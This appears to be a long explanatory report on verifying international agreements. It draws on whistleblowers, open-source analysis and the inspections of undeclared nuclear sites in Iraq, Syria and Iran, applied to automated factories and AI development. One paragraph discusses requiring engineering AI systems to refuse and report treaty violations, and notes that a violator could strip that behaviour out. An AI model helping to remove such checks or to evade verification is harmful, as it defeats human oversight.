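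These visits should take little time. If 300 employees each came for twenty minutes a quarter, the interviews would take 100 hours. But people who work at an undeclared site are unlikely to be on the list of employees to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such lists against publications, social media and the usual staff numbers for a project. These checks could reveal a researcher left off the list more easily than an electrician. The visits might still reach people from a hidden site if they also worked for a declared company, such as a supplier or builder.

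*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as "likely to be effective", but Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear because a violator could choose a few loyal people, watch them closely and tell each only what they need to know. It is unclear whether rewards would overcome these precautions.

### Checking a tip

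Rewards also attract false reports, and people with political motives may supply them for free. Some Iraqi defectors described real weapons sites, while others made up their accounts. Baker and colleagues would pay a reward only after the verifier had independently confirmed the allegation.

An analyst can start by dividing a tip into claims that other evidence could confirm or contradict. Suppose an electrician reports wiring an unstaffed robot plant behind a furniture warehouse in the spring of 2025. Archived images may show whether builders were there then. A local supplier may have records of the transformers, and the electrician should be able to describe layout details that no picture shows.

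A correct detail is most convincing when the informant could not have learnt it from public sources. The analyst should also ask about things the informant is unlikely to know, because someone who has an answer to everything may be guessing. A second informant helps only if the two have not spoken to each other or heard the story from the same person. The Sunday Times had nuclear scientists question Vanunu and examine his photographs before it published his account.

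### Whether automation removes the witnesses

A dark factory may have nine people who could report it, compared with hundreds at a staffed one. AI development could also lose witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they expect personnel-based checks to weaken as AI takes over more of this work. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers.

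There is little good evidence on how quickly a secret becomes less safe as more people share it. The physicist David Robert Grimes published a simple model in 2016:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−rate × people × years)

Grimes used three secrets that came out, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate how likely each person who knows a secret is to expose it. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per year. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have an 8% chance of exposure over twenty years, and one known to nine people would have a chance of less than 0.1%. The rate may be too low, because Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the people keeping the secret. It may also be too high, because his sample could not include secrets that never came out.

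A large workforce alone is poor protection against cheating, although a verifier needs only one insider willing to reveal it. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had joined, with tens of thousands of employees, many of whom knew only a civilian cover story. Western governments had suspicions but learnt the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989, some fifteen years after its main expansion began. The American project to build the atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers until 1945, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

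The main reply to the missing-witness argument is that an automated site still needs people, even if few of them operate it. For a hidden data centre, Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and the people who handle contracts and payments. A robot factory would need similar people, plus the engineers who design the line.

To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, suppose 500 people spend two years building a factory, which then runs for twenty years with either 1,000 workers or nine.

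| | Person-years of building | Person-years of running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed factory | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| Automated factory | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |

Automation removes about 94% of the person-years in this example, and construction accounts for most of the rest. The verifier would therefore have the best chance of finding an informant during construction or soon afterwards. If the factory already existed, the dismissed operators would know about its automation, but the builders would not.

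Builders, drivers and guards can report that a site exists, but the people most likely to know whether anyone controls it are the engineers who wrote or installed the software, and they may be few, well paid and loyal. Automation therefore makes evidence about control scarcer than evidence about existence. Baker and colleagues mention an unusual remedy, which is to require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would become another human witness.

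### Searching open sources

Open-source analysts use information that anyone can obtain legally, and they often begin with a document rather than an image. Suppose a company nobody has heard of advertises for two robot maintenance technicians in a small town. An analyst might proceed as follows:

1. **Company records.** The business register gives an address and shows that one director also works for a large manufacturer.
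2. **Permits.** The planning file describes a warehouse with parking for 20 cars but an electrical connection of 8 MW. That is far too much power for an ordinary warehouse.
3. **Social media.** A lorry driver complains online about waiting at the site and posts a picture of crates with the name of a robot maker on them.
4. **Satellite images.** Archived images show when the work began, and newer ones show steady deliveries but few cars.

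Public records can show when a plant loses its operators. In the United States, large employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, as Tesla did in June 2018. If an employer gave notice to most of a plant's operators and the plant kept running, that would be a strong lead for inspectors looking for undeclared automation.

A government hiding a factory can keep it out of the registers and order drivers not to post pictures. Even so, private analysts have found large military sites that governments had not announced. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute revealed that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province.

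Analysts had recently seen China build silos under large inflatable domes at a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. Eveleth looked for similar structures in commercial images of China's northern deserts. Near Yumen he found a regular grid of domes and cleared ground, spaced about three kilometres apart, and older images showed the work had begun the year before. The trenches, bunkers and domes fitted a missile field much better than the wind farm that some Chinese commentators claimed it was.

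Once the pattern was known, other researchers found it elsewhere. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, where domes already covered at least 14 silos and the layout suggested about 110. In August a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute identified a third field. American intelligence may well have known about the sites already. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

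The domes hid the silos but made the construction sites easy to recognise, and there were few other buildings nearby to cause false alarms. No agreement required China to declare the silos, so it may have made little effort to conceal them. A dark factory on an industrial estate would be much harder to find this way. Eveleth knew what a silo under construction looked like, but analysts have no comparable images of factories known to run without operators.

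## Undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites had photographed Iraq's main uranium enrichment plant, but analysts did not know what it was for. They later had the same trouble with a nuclear reactor in Syria. Both buildings stood in plain view, and outsiders understood their purpose only once they had evidence from inside.

### A secret programme beside an inspected one

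Iraq's safeguards agreement has been in force since 29 February 1972, according to the IAEA's list of treaties. Most of what Iraq declared under it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre south-east of Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year to check the research reactors' fuel, which included enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The checks were accurate, and in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all the fuel in place.

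Inspectors at Tuwaitha visited only the declared reactors and stores. In some of the site's dozens of other buildings, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. Between visits, the scientists also used an inspected reactor to irradiate undeclared uranium, from which they extracted a few grams of plutonium.

Iraq's largest secret project was electromagnetic isotope separation. Machines called calutrons give uranium atoms an electric charge and fire them through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet, which bends their path into a curve:

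radius = √(2 × mass × voltage ÷ charge) ÷ magnetic field

Uranium-235, which bombs need, is slightly lighter than the common uranium-238 and therefore curves more tightly. The radii differ by a factor of √(238 ÷ 235), or about 0.64%. In Iraq's larger machines, where the atoms travelled half a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams landed about 15 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them.

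Each machine collects very little, so Iraq planned to install 90 at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and hoped to make about 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium there each year. Eight machines were running when coalition aircraft bombed the plant in early 1991. The aircraft also bombed a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, south of Mosul, which was still under construction and held no nuclear material, according to a CIA account in Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*.

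### Why analysts misread Tarmiya

Tarmiya should have been easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Its magnets and vacuum pumps would have needed on the order of 100 MW at full capacity, about a thousand times as much as a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. Its halls were large, and Iraq built them from scratch within a few years.

Tarmiya was hard to identify mainly because nobody expected Iraq to use calutrons. The United States had used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them as wasteful and published much of the design. Analysts looking for an Iraqi enrichment plant expected centrifuges, and Tarmiya did not resemble a centrifuge plant.

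Iraq had also removed some of the usual clues. The plant lay inside a larger military zone, so it did not need a conspicuous fence of its own. Buried cables brought the electricity from a substation several kilometres away. The image therefore showed a group of big industrial buildings similar to many others in Iraq.

The matching layouts of Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat showed only that the two Iraqi plants had the same purpose, so inspectors could identify Ash Sharqat once they knew what Tarmiya was. The duplication might still have been a clue, because a country rarely builds two copies of a large and unusual factory without a strong reason.

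When the bombing campaign began, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the air war.

The first IAEA team to visit Tarmiya, in May 1991, walked through the plant's damaged halls but could not identify its purpose. The team's hosts said the plant made electrical transformers, which would account for the heavy cranes and large power supply. The inspectors had doubts, but the plant was identified only after specialists studied their photographs. A robot factory would pose a similar problem, because an inspector who had never seen one run without operators might accept an ordinary explanation for its equipment.

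### The inspections of 1991

The inspectors were in Iraq under UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991 and gave the IAEA the task of finding and dismantling Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and proposed sites for the IAEA to inspect. Zanders, Hart and colleagues (2003), in *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe a mandate for complete access to any site in Iraq. The commission could also inspect several places at once, which made it harder for officials to prepare each one.

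The Security Council had expected the inspectors mainly to check Iraq's declarations. But Iraq's first declaration left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and all research on the weapon itself, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

Three kinds of evidence exposed the omission within about two months. After the war, satellite images showed Iraqi crews moving large metal discs, and where they were taking them, but analysts could not explain the discs. By several accounts, a chemist who had worked on the wartime American calutrons recognised them as magnet parts. An Iraqi who had worked on the programme also gave himself up to American forces in northern Iraq and described it, including the enrichment method. American laboratories reportedly found traces of enriched uranium, which pointed to enrichment work, on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha in 1990 as human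 shields.

In late June a second IAEA team, under the American inspector David Kay, went to look for the discs. Iraqi officials kept it out of a military site at Abu Ghraib for three days, and by the time they let it in, the objects that satellites had photographed there were gone. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another military site, near Fallujah, and guards stopped it at the gate. Some of the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw dozens of lorries leaving by another exit. Others drove after the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The pictures showed calutron parts, some barely covered.

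The Security Council sent senior officials to Baghdad, and on 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium. It still denied that it had wanted a bomb. Later that summer the inspectors measured and photographed huge magnet poles, and the IAEA published pictures of them in its Bulletin in 1992. Inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloth to collect samples, which helped them check where Iraq had processed uranium and how far it had enriched it.

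The strongest proof of a weapons programme was a progress report on the design of a bomb, because magnets and enriched uranium would also have been consistent with a badly run civilian project. Inspectors found the report in September 1991, among the programme's records in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in the car park for four days because they refused to give the documents back.

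These results depended on conditions that an ordinary treaty would lack. Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council could keep sanctions in place until the inspectors were satisfied, and American forces were close enough to make threats credible. The United States also passed on recent satellite pictures of particular lorries and sites, without which Kay's team would not have known where to go.

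### What the inspectors still missed

Iraq concealed parts of the programme for another four years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over a large store of documents that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm.

The documents and later interviews revealed a crash programme, begun in the second half of 1990, to extract the highly enriched uranium from the fuel at Tuwaitha and make a single bomb. The inspectors who counted that fuel in November 1990 were right about its location but did not know about the plan. Iraq also admitted that its centrifuge work had been centred at Rashidiya, in Baghdad, not at Tuwaitha as it had claimed.

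UNSCOM had a similar experience. Sellström, a former chief inspector for the commission, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Iraq's first declaration of its weapons was three pages long and its last was more than ten thousand. He writes that the commission spent most of its eight years "helping" Iraq to declare its programmes fully and could never guarantee that nothing remained.

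Inspectors also spent time on sites that proved irrelevant. A United Nations document from early 1992 describes how the tenth IAEA team searched an industrial site in Salah al-Din province because UNSCOM suspected that it might contain an underground reactor for making plutonium. No such reactor was ever found. Disproving the suspicion required a detailed inspection of the whole area, which Iraq would have had good reason to refuse if it had been free to.

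Iraq later regained some of that freedom. A February 1998 memorandum restricted inspections of Saddam Hussein's presidential sites by requiring diplomats to accompany the inspectors and giving Iraq advance notice and the names of the team. According to Zanders and colleagues, this broke with the principle of access to any site at any time. The inspectors left in December 1998 after further obstruction, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. By then the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make nuclear material for a weapon, although it could not exclude small hidden remnants.

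Sellström concludes that activities with large and cumbersome logistics are difficult to hide, while "garage"-type programmes are much harder to detect. That conclusion draws on chemical and biological inspections, and the Tarmiya plant only partly supports it. The plant was large enough to be visible, but no one could tell from its size what it was. Its size helped detection more after the war, when Iraq had to move heavy magnets quickly and under observation.

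### North Korea and the special inspection

The IAEA already had a legal means of going beyond declared sites. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it can request a special inspection if the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. In February 1992, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors confirmed that special inspections could include undeclared locations. The state still has to let the inspectors in. If it refuses, the Board can declare the matter urgent and demand access, then report the state to the Security Council.

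North Korea was the first real test. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where it had done the work and sent the samples for analysis.

The age of the plutonium gave the discrepancy away. One form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at a rate of about 5% a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place:

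years since separation = 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.3 years. Plutonium separated three years before measurement has about three times as much americium, relative to plutonium-241, as plutonium separated one year before. The samples from North Korea indicated that plutonium was separated in at least three batches, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

American satellite images showed two places near the laboratory that seemed to hold undeclared waste. North Korea had covered one of them with earth and planted trees on it. Waste from the missing batches would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

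In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both waste sites, and the Board supported him after seeing the images. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors. The inspectors never entered either site.

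The sampling worked very well, but at a laboratory that North Korea had declared and opened. When the IAEA requested a special inspection, North Korea formally refused, which made the dispute impossible to ignore. The IAEA had carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, but at Romania's invitation. The request to North Korea remains the only one it has made against a state's will.

### The Additional Protocol

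After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA wanted a way to visit more locations without accusing anyone. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, provides one. A state that accepts it has to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then check these places at short notice, which the Protocol calls complementary access.

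| Kind of access | Where inspectors may go | Notice | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Agreed points in declared facilities | 24 hours to a week; some visits unannounced | Covers only declared material |
| Complementary access during an inspection | Any building on the same nuclear site | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases | The state may shield secrets |
| Complementary access elsewhere | Other declared places, and any location the agency names for taking samples | 24 hours | At an undeclared place, the state may offer an alternative if it cannot give access |
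| Special inspection | Any location relevant to the agency's questions | As soon as possible after consultation | Needs the state's agreement or pressure from the Board |
| Resolution 687, in Iraq | Anywhere | None | Depended on support from the Security Council |

Access on two hours' notice could have made a large difference at Tuwaitha. An inspector there to count reactor fuel could have asked to see a building across the road the same morning. In two hours, Iraqi staff could have hidden documents but not a room full of magnets, and traces of uranium are very hard to remove completely.

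The Protocol would have been less useful at a site like Tarmiya. Inspectors have no general right to search an undeclared industrial plant. If they have a question about one, they normally have to explain it to the state and give the state a chance to answer. They can then ask to take environmental samples at the plant, and if the results do not answer the question, they can look around and measure radiation. They would also have needed a reason to choose Tarmiya, which nobody had before 1991.

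Inspection under the Protocol relies on violations leaving residue. A three-day delay at Abu Ghraib let Iraq remove whole pieces of equipment, but a sample taken there weeks later might still have shown uranium. An automated factory would leave no comparable residue, and its owner could bring operators into the control room well within 24 hours.

A state can also decline to sign an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq signed one only in 2008, five years after Saddam Hussein fell. Syria had not accepted one when the IAEA began to investigate it that year.

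### The reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria built its reactor in a side valley of the Euphrates in the eastern province of Dair Alzour, at a site also known as al-Kibar. Construction probably began around 2001. The reactor closely resembled North Korea's older one at Yongbyon, which uses natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium. American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor.

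The two reactors looked quite different from above. At Dair Alzour the builders added thin outer walls and a flat roof that hid the familiar outline of the reactor hall. They put part of the building below ground and buried the pipes for cooling water from the river. The reactor had no cooling tower because the river would carry away the heat.

The site also had none of the defences that analysts expect around a nuclear weapons project, such as anti-aircraft guns, watchtowers or a heavy fence. Syria later cited this as evidence that the building could not have been a reactor, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). But Tarmiya had no obvious fence of its own either. Visible security helps keep intruders out but also makes a site easier for satellite analysts to find, so its absence is weak evidence that the site is harmless.

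American analysts noticed the building before they could identify it. They knew that North Korean nuclear officials had been visiting Syria, and they had images of a large square structure near the river, which an official later called enigmatic. It had no obvious purpose and could have been a water-treatment works or a warehouse.

The breakthrough came from photographs taken at the site. By most published accounts, Israeli agents copied them in early 2007 from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. They showed the building before its outer walls went up, as well as its interior, including the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes on top of it, which matched the reactor at Yongbyon. Israel shared the photographs with the United States, whose analysts compared them with their own satellite images and confirmed that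 both showed the same building.

They were then highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. A weapons programme would also need a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, and nobody had found one or learned where Syria would get fuel for the reactor.

Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. It did not publicly admit the attack until March 2018 (IAEA, 2025).

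### One visit in June 2008

The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, seven months after the bombing. By then Syria had removed the wreckage, levelled the ground and put up a new building on the same spot. It allowed inspectors to visit once, in June 2008.

The inspectors found particles of chemically processed natural uranium in soil samples. Syria had not declared any such material there and suggested that the uranium had come from Israel's missiles, but the IAEA judged this unlikely. Weapons makers use uranium in some munitions because it is very dense, but they normally use depleted uranium, which contains about 0.2 to 0.3% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, and laboratories can easily tell the two apart.

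Particles alone could not show that the building had been a reactor, because they were also consistent with a uranium store or a laboratory. The IAEA compared the building's dimensions with those of known reactors and calculated that the pumps on the river could have cooled a reactor of about 25 MW. It also looked at what Syria had tried to buy.

The agency asked to see three other places it thought were connected to the site. Syria refused, and satellite images showed people landscaping the ground and removing containers after the request. Syria maintained that the bombed building had been part of a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post.

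In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) restates that finding. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its obligations and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

### Why the agency did not request a special inspection

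The IAEA could have requested a special inspection of the three other places at any time after Syria refused. In 2009 James Acton, Mark Fitzpatrick and Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspectors, publicly urged it to do so. The agency never requested one and has not fully explained why.

In 1993 North Korea refused a request for a special inspection and announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. Syria would probably have refused such a request too, and perhaps also announced its withdrawal, and the inspectors would have learnt nothing new. The inspections in Iraq had worked because the Security Council was willing to enforce them, but Russia and China opposed even the 2011 finding against Syria.

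The chance of finding something was also shrinking. Syria had cleared the main site before the agency knew about it and had time to clean the other three. An inspection that found nothing would have strengthened Syria's denial without showing that it was true.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing the Syrian site before the agency could inspect it and the United States for sharing its information late. After the failed search for Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003, many governments were reluctant to rely on an American briefing. ElBaradei said in June 2008 that he had seen no evidence that Syria had the experts or the fuel for a large nuclear programme.

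These reasons explain the agency's caution but do not show that the decision was right. A refusal in 2008 would have given the Board a clear breach to act on three years before it acted. The sites Syria was protecting also turned out to contain evidence.

### What a new government revealed

In 2024, shortly before it fell, Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three related places. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium. More than 15 years of cleaning, landscaping and civil war had not removed them. The new government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors unrestricted access, according to Kroepke's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (2025).

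The largest discovery was at a site the IAEA had never asked to visit. Syria reported the undeclared site to the agency on 17 July 2026, and inspectors went there in August. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told reporters that they had to break through walls and squeeze along narrow passages (Antena 3, *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*). Behind the walls they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 55 tonnes of it were in fuel rods.

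The similar reactor at Yongbyon holds roughly 50 tonnes of uranium, so the rods would have been about enough to fill Syria's. This fits Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026), in which Grossi describes the reactor as almost complete. In 2008, ElBaradei had seen no sign of fuel, and American analysts had doubted that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they could not find its other parts. The agency now says that Syria made the fuel itself, so the failure to find a fuel plant was poor evidence that none existed.

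The material was easy to hide because uranium metal is so dense:

73 tonnes ÷ 19 tonnes per cubic metre ≈ 3.8 cubic metres

Packed solid, the natural uranium would fit into a small van, though it would be too heavy for the van to carry. It also gives off too little heat or radiation for a satellite to detect. The reactor, by contrast, needed a building tens of metres across and a pumping station.

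Accounts differ on who found the store. A joint statement by Grossi and Syria's foreign minister, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, says that Syria had "acted on its own initiative". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites Israeli and American officials who said Israel had closely monitored a store called Site 99 for two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. The United States then raised the matter with Syrian officials, who said they had not known about the material. Site 99 appears to be the same place, and the Israeli and American account is more detailed, although those officials had an interest in taking credit.

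One official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. The inspectors found metal, most of it already in rods. The official may have been speaking loosely, or there may have been yellowcake as well. The difference matters because yellowcake is an early product that a country could hold for many reasons, while finished rods imply a reactor to put them in. Two years of surveillance had shown that something nuclear was there, but inspectors had to visit the site to identify it.

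At Dair Alzour, inspectors and Syrian experts dug beneath the concrete that Assad's government had left over the site. On 29 August the agency confirmed that the cooling system they had uncovered was consistent with a reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The agency also linked one of the three related places to fuel production and another to planned reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from used fuel. These findings make a weapons programme much more likely than it seemed in 2007. Grossi said that the reactor's design was very efficient at producing weapons material but that he could not judge Syria's intentions.

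Press accounts differ on how firmly the confidential report states its main finding. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the report establishes that Syria failed to declare a reactor under construction. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the agency still calls this "very likely", the phrase it used in 2011. Whichever account is right, the evidence is far stronger now than it was in 2011.

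On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the finding of non-compliance by consensus. The uranium remains in Syria, where the IAEA monitors it with cameras. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* points out that some questions remain open, including how much North Korea helped with plutonium separation. North Korean records or witnesses could probably answer that, but the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

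## Undeclared nuclear sites in Iran

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since May 1974. Since 2002, foreign governments and an exile group have repeatedly named sites that Iran had not reported, and inspectors have tried to establish what Iran did there. The table lists the eight main sites up to 2020. Most dates in the second column are approximate because they rest on Iran's statements or on later reconstruction.

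| Site | Work began | Who pointed it out | First inspection | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, enrichment plant | About 2000 | Exile group, August 2002; US intelligence may have known earlier | February 2003 | Number of centrifuges installed and planned |
| Arak, heavy-water plant | Late 1990s | Same group, same day | 2003 | Iran's confirmation of the plant |
| Kalaye Electric, centrifuge workshop | 1995 | Same group, early 2003 | 2003; samples in August | Particles of enriched uranium |
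| Lavizan-Shian, military research centre | 1989 | Same group, May 2003 | June 2004, after demolition | No uranium in the samples |
| Fordow, enrichment plant | 2006, or 2007 according to Iran | American, British and French intelligence; public in September 2009 | October 2009 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none installed |
| Turquzabad, store | 2009 | Israeli intelligence; public in September 2018 | February 2019 | Particles of processed uranium |
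| Varamin, uranium processing | 1999 | Probably Israeli intelligence; the IAEA raised it in 2019 | 2020 | Particles of processed uranium |
| Marivan, explosives tests | By 2003 | Probably Israeli intelligence; the IAEA raised it in 2019 | 2020 | Particles of processed uranium |

The eight sites were exposed between about two and twenty years after work began, with a median delay of about eight years. The true delays are probably longer, because the table omits any site that nobody has found. Inspectors usually gained access within about a year of exposure. Neither the IAEA nor private satellite analysts seem to have found any of the eight first, although both helped work out what some of them were for.

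### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two sites. Iran was building large underground halls at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The group identified both locations correctly but described Natanz as a fuel-production plant. In December, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a private American organisation, used commercial satellite images to argue that it was a centrifuge plant.

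Accounts differ on who found Natanz, and no public document settles the question. The group credits its own sources inside Iran. Several American analysts believe US intelligence was already watching the site, and some journalists have reported that Israel passed the information to the group.

Iran acknowledged its centrifuge programme when ElBaradei visited on 20 and 21 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). His team learnt that a pilot plant at Natanz already held more than 100 centrifuges and that Iran planned more than 50,000 for the underground halls, numbers that satellite images could not have provided.

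Iran had probably broken no rule by leaving the two construction sites undeclared. The IAEA (2003) noted that a heavy water plant does not count as a nuclear facility under a standard safeguards agreement. At the time, Iran had to describe a new enrichment plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, which requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build.

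The drafters of a treaty on automated factories would have to choose between similar rules. If owners had to report a plant only shortly before it began running without operators, an undeclared plant that an analyst found half-built would not violate the treaty.

### Kalaye Electric

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran that supposedly made watches. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there, but it did not have to declare that work. In June, the IAEA (2003) reported that Iran denied using nuclear material anywhere in its centrifuge work and said it had done all its testing through simulations. The agency doubted this and proposed sending experts to assess how Iran could have got so far without testing a centrifuge on uranium.

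One discrepancy in Iran's accounts already pointed to such tests. In 1991 Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and 1.9 kg of it was missing. Iran said the gas had leaked from its cylinders.

Inspectors first asked to see the Kalaye Electric workshop in February 2003, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. By then it had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA discussed with Iranian officials on 16 September. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride gas at the workshop between 1999 and 2002.

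The highly enriched particles suggested that Iran had enriched uranium further than it had admitted. Iran said they had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. In 2005 the IAEA compared them with samples from Pakistani parts, and most of the results supported Iran's explanation. The particles had exposed the secret tests, but they would have been misleading evidence of how far Iran's enrichment had advanced.

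### How swipe samples work

Inspectors wipe walls, equipment and ventilation ducts with squares of clean cotton cloth and seal each cloth in a bag. Laboratories then search the dust for uranium and measure the isotopes in individual particles. A particle containing 3% or 60% uranium-235, far above the 0.7% in natural uranium, must have come from enrichment. Laboratories can also recognise processed natural uranium.

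A single particle can be enough. One grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 92 million of those atoms are uranium-235. If the instrument registers one atom in a hundred, it counts about 920,000 of them, and the random error in that count is:

1 ÷ √920,000 ≈ 0.1%

This is easily precise enough to distinguish natural from enriched uranium. The harder task is usually finding the right particle among millions of specks of ordinary dust.

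When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms a fine powder that settles in cracks, drains and ducts. Workers can remove every centrifuge from a building in a few days, but to be sure of leaving no trace, they would also have to remove or clean every surface the powder might have reached.

Swipe sampling has limits even when it finds nuclear particles. Particles can travel on shoes, tools and second-hand equipment, and a swipe usually does not show when they arrived. Inspectors also need an explanation for what they find. In January 2023, samples from Fordow, by then a declared plant, contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process, and the IAEA later judged that the evidence was not inconsistent with this.

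### Lavizan-Shian and Fordow

Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, housed a military physics centre. An Iranian exile group named the site in May 2003 and accused Iran of developing biological weapons there. Between August 2003 and March 2004, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away soil. The Institute for Science and International Security published before-and-after satellite images in June 2004, and inspectors visited later that month.

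Inspectors found no nuclear material in their samples, but the demolition had made finding any very unlikely. Iran said the land had gone back to the city of Tehran, which was turning it into a park. When the IAEA reopened the case in 2019, it did not seek to take samples there because of the "extensive" sanitisation (IAEA, 2025). Analysts could see from the images that Iran had removed something in a hurry, but they could not tell what it was.

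Fordow was the clearest success for intelligence services. On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching it for several years. Four days before the announcement, Iran had written to the IAEA about a new plant without giving its location. Western officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran said it was reporting the plant voluntarily and earlier than required. The exile group also claims to have reported tunnels near Qom in 2005.

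The dispute over whether Iran had broken the rules depended partly on when construction began. According to a UK government paper, Iran stopped applying the rule on early design information in March 2007. Iran said it decided later that year to build Fordow. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop the rule on its own. The agency also had commercial satellite images showing construction at the site in 2006, when Iran still accepted the rule. The images did not show whether the tunnels were already meant for centrifuges.

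### Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages of Iranian nuclear records. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment in a different warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. Satellite images showed shipping containers leaving the site that year. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

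The IAEA also wanted to visit Varamin, near Tehran, where it suspected Iran had processed uranium, and Marivan, in the south, where it suspected Iran had carried out tests with explosives. Iran refused access for about seven months in 2020, until after the Board of Governors called on it to cooperate. Inspectors found processed uranium at both places, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004.

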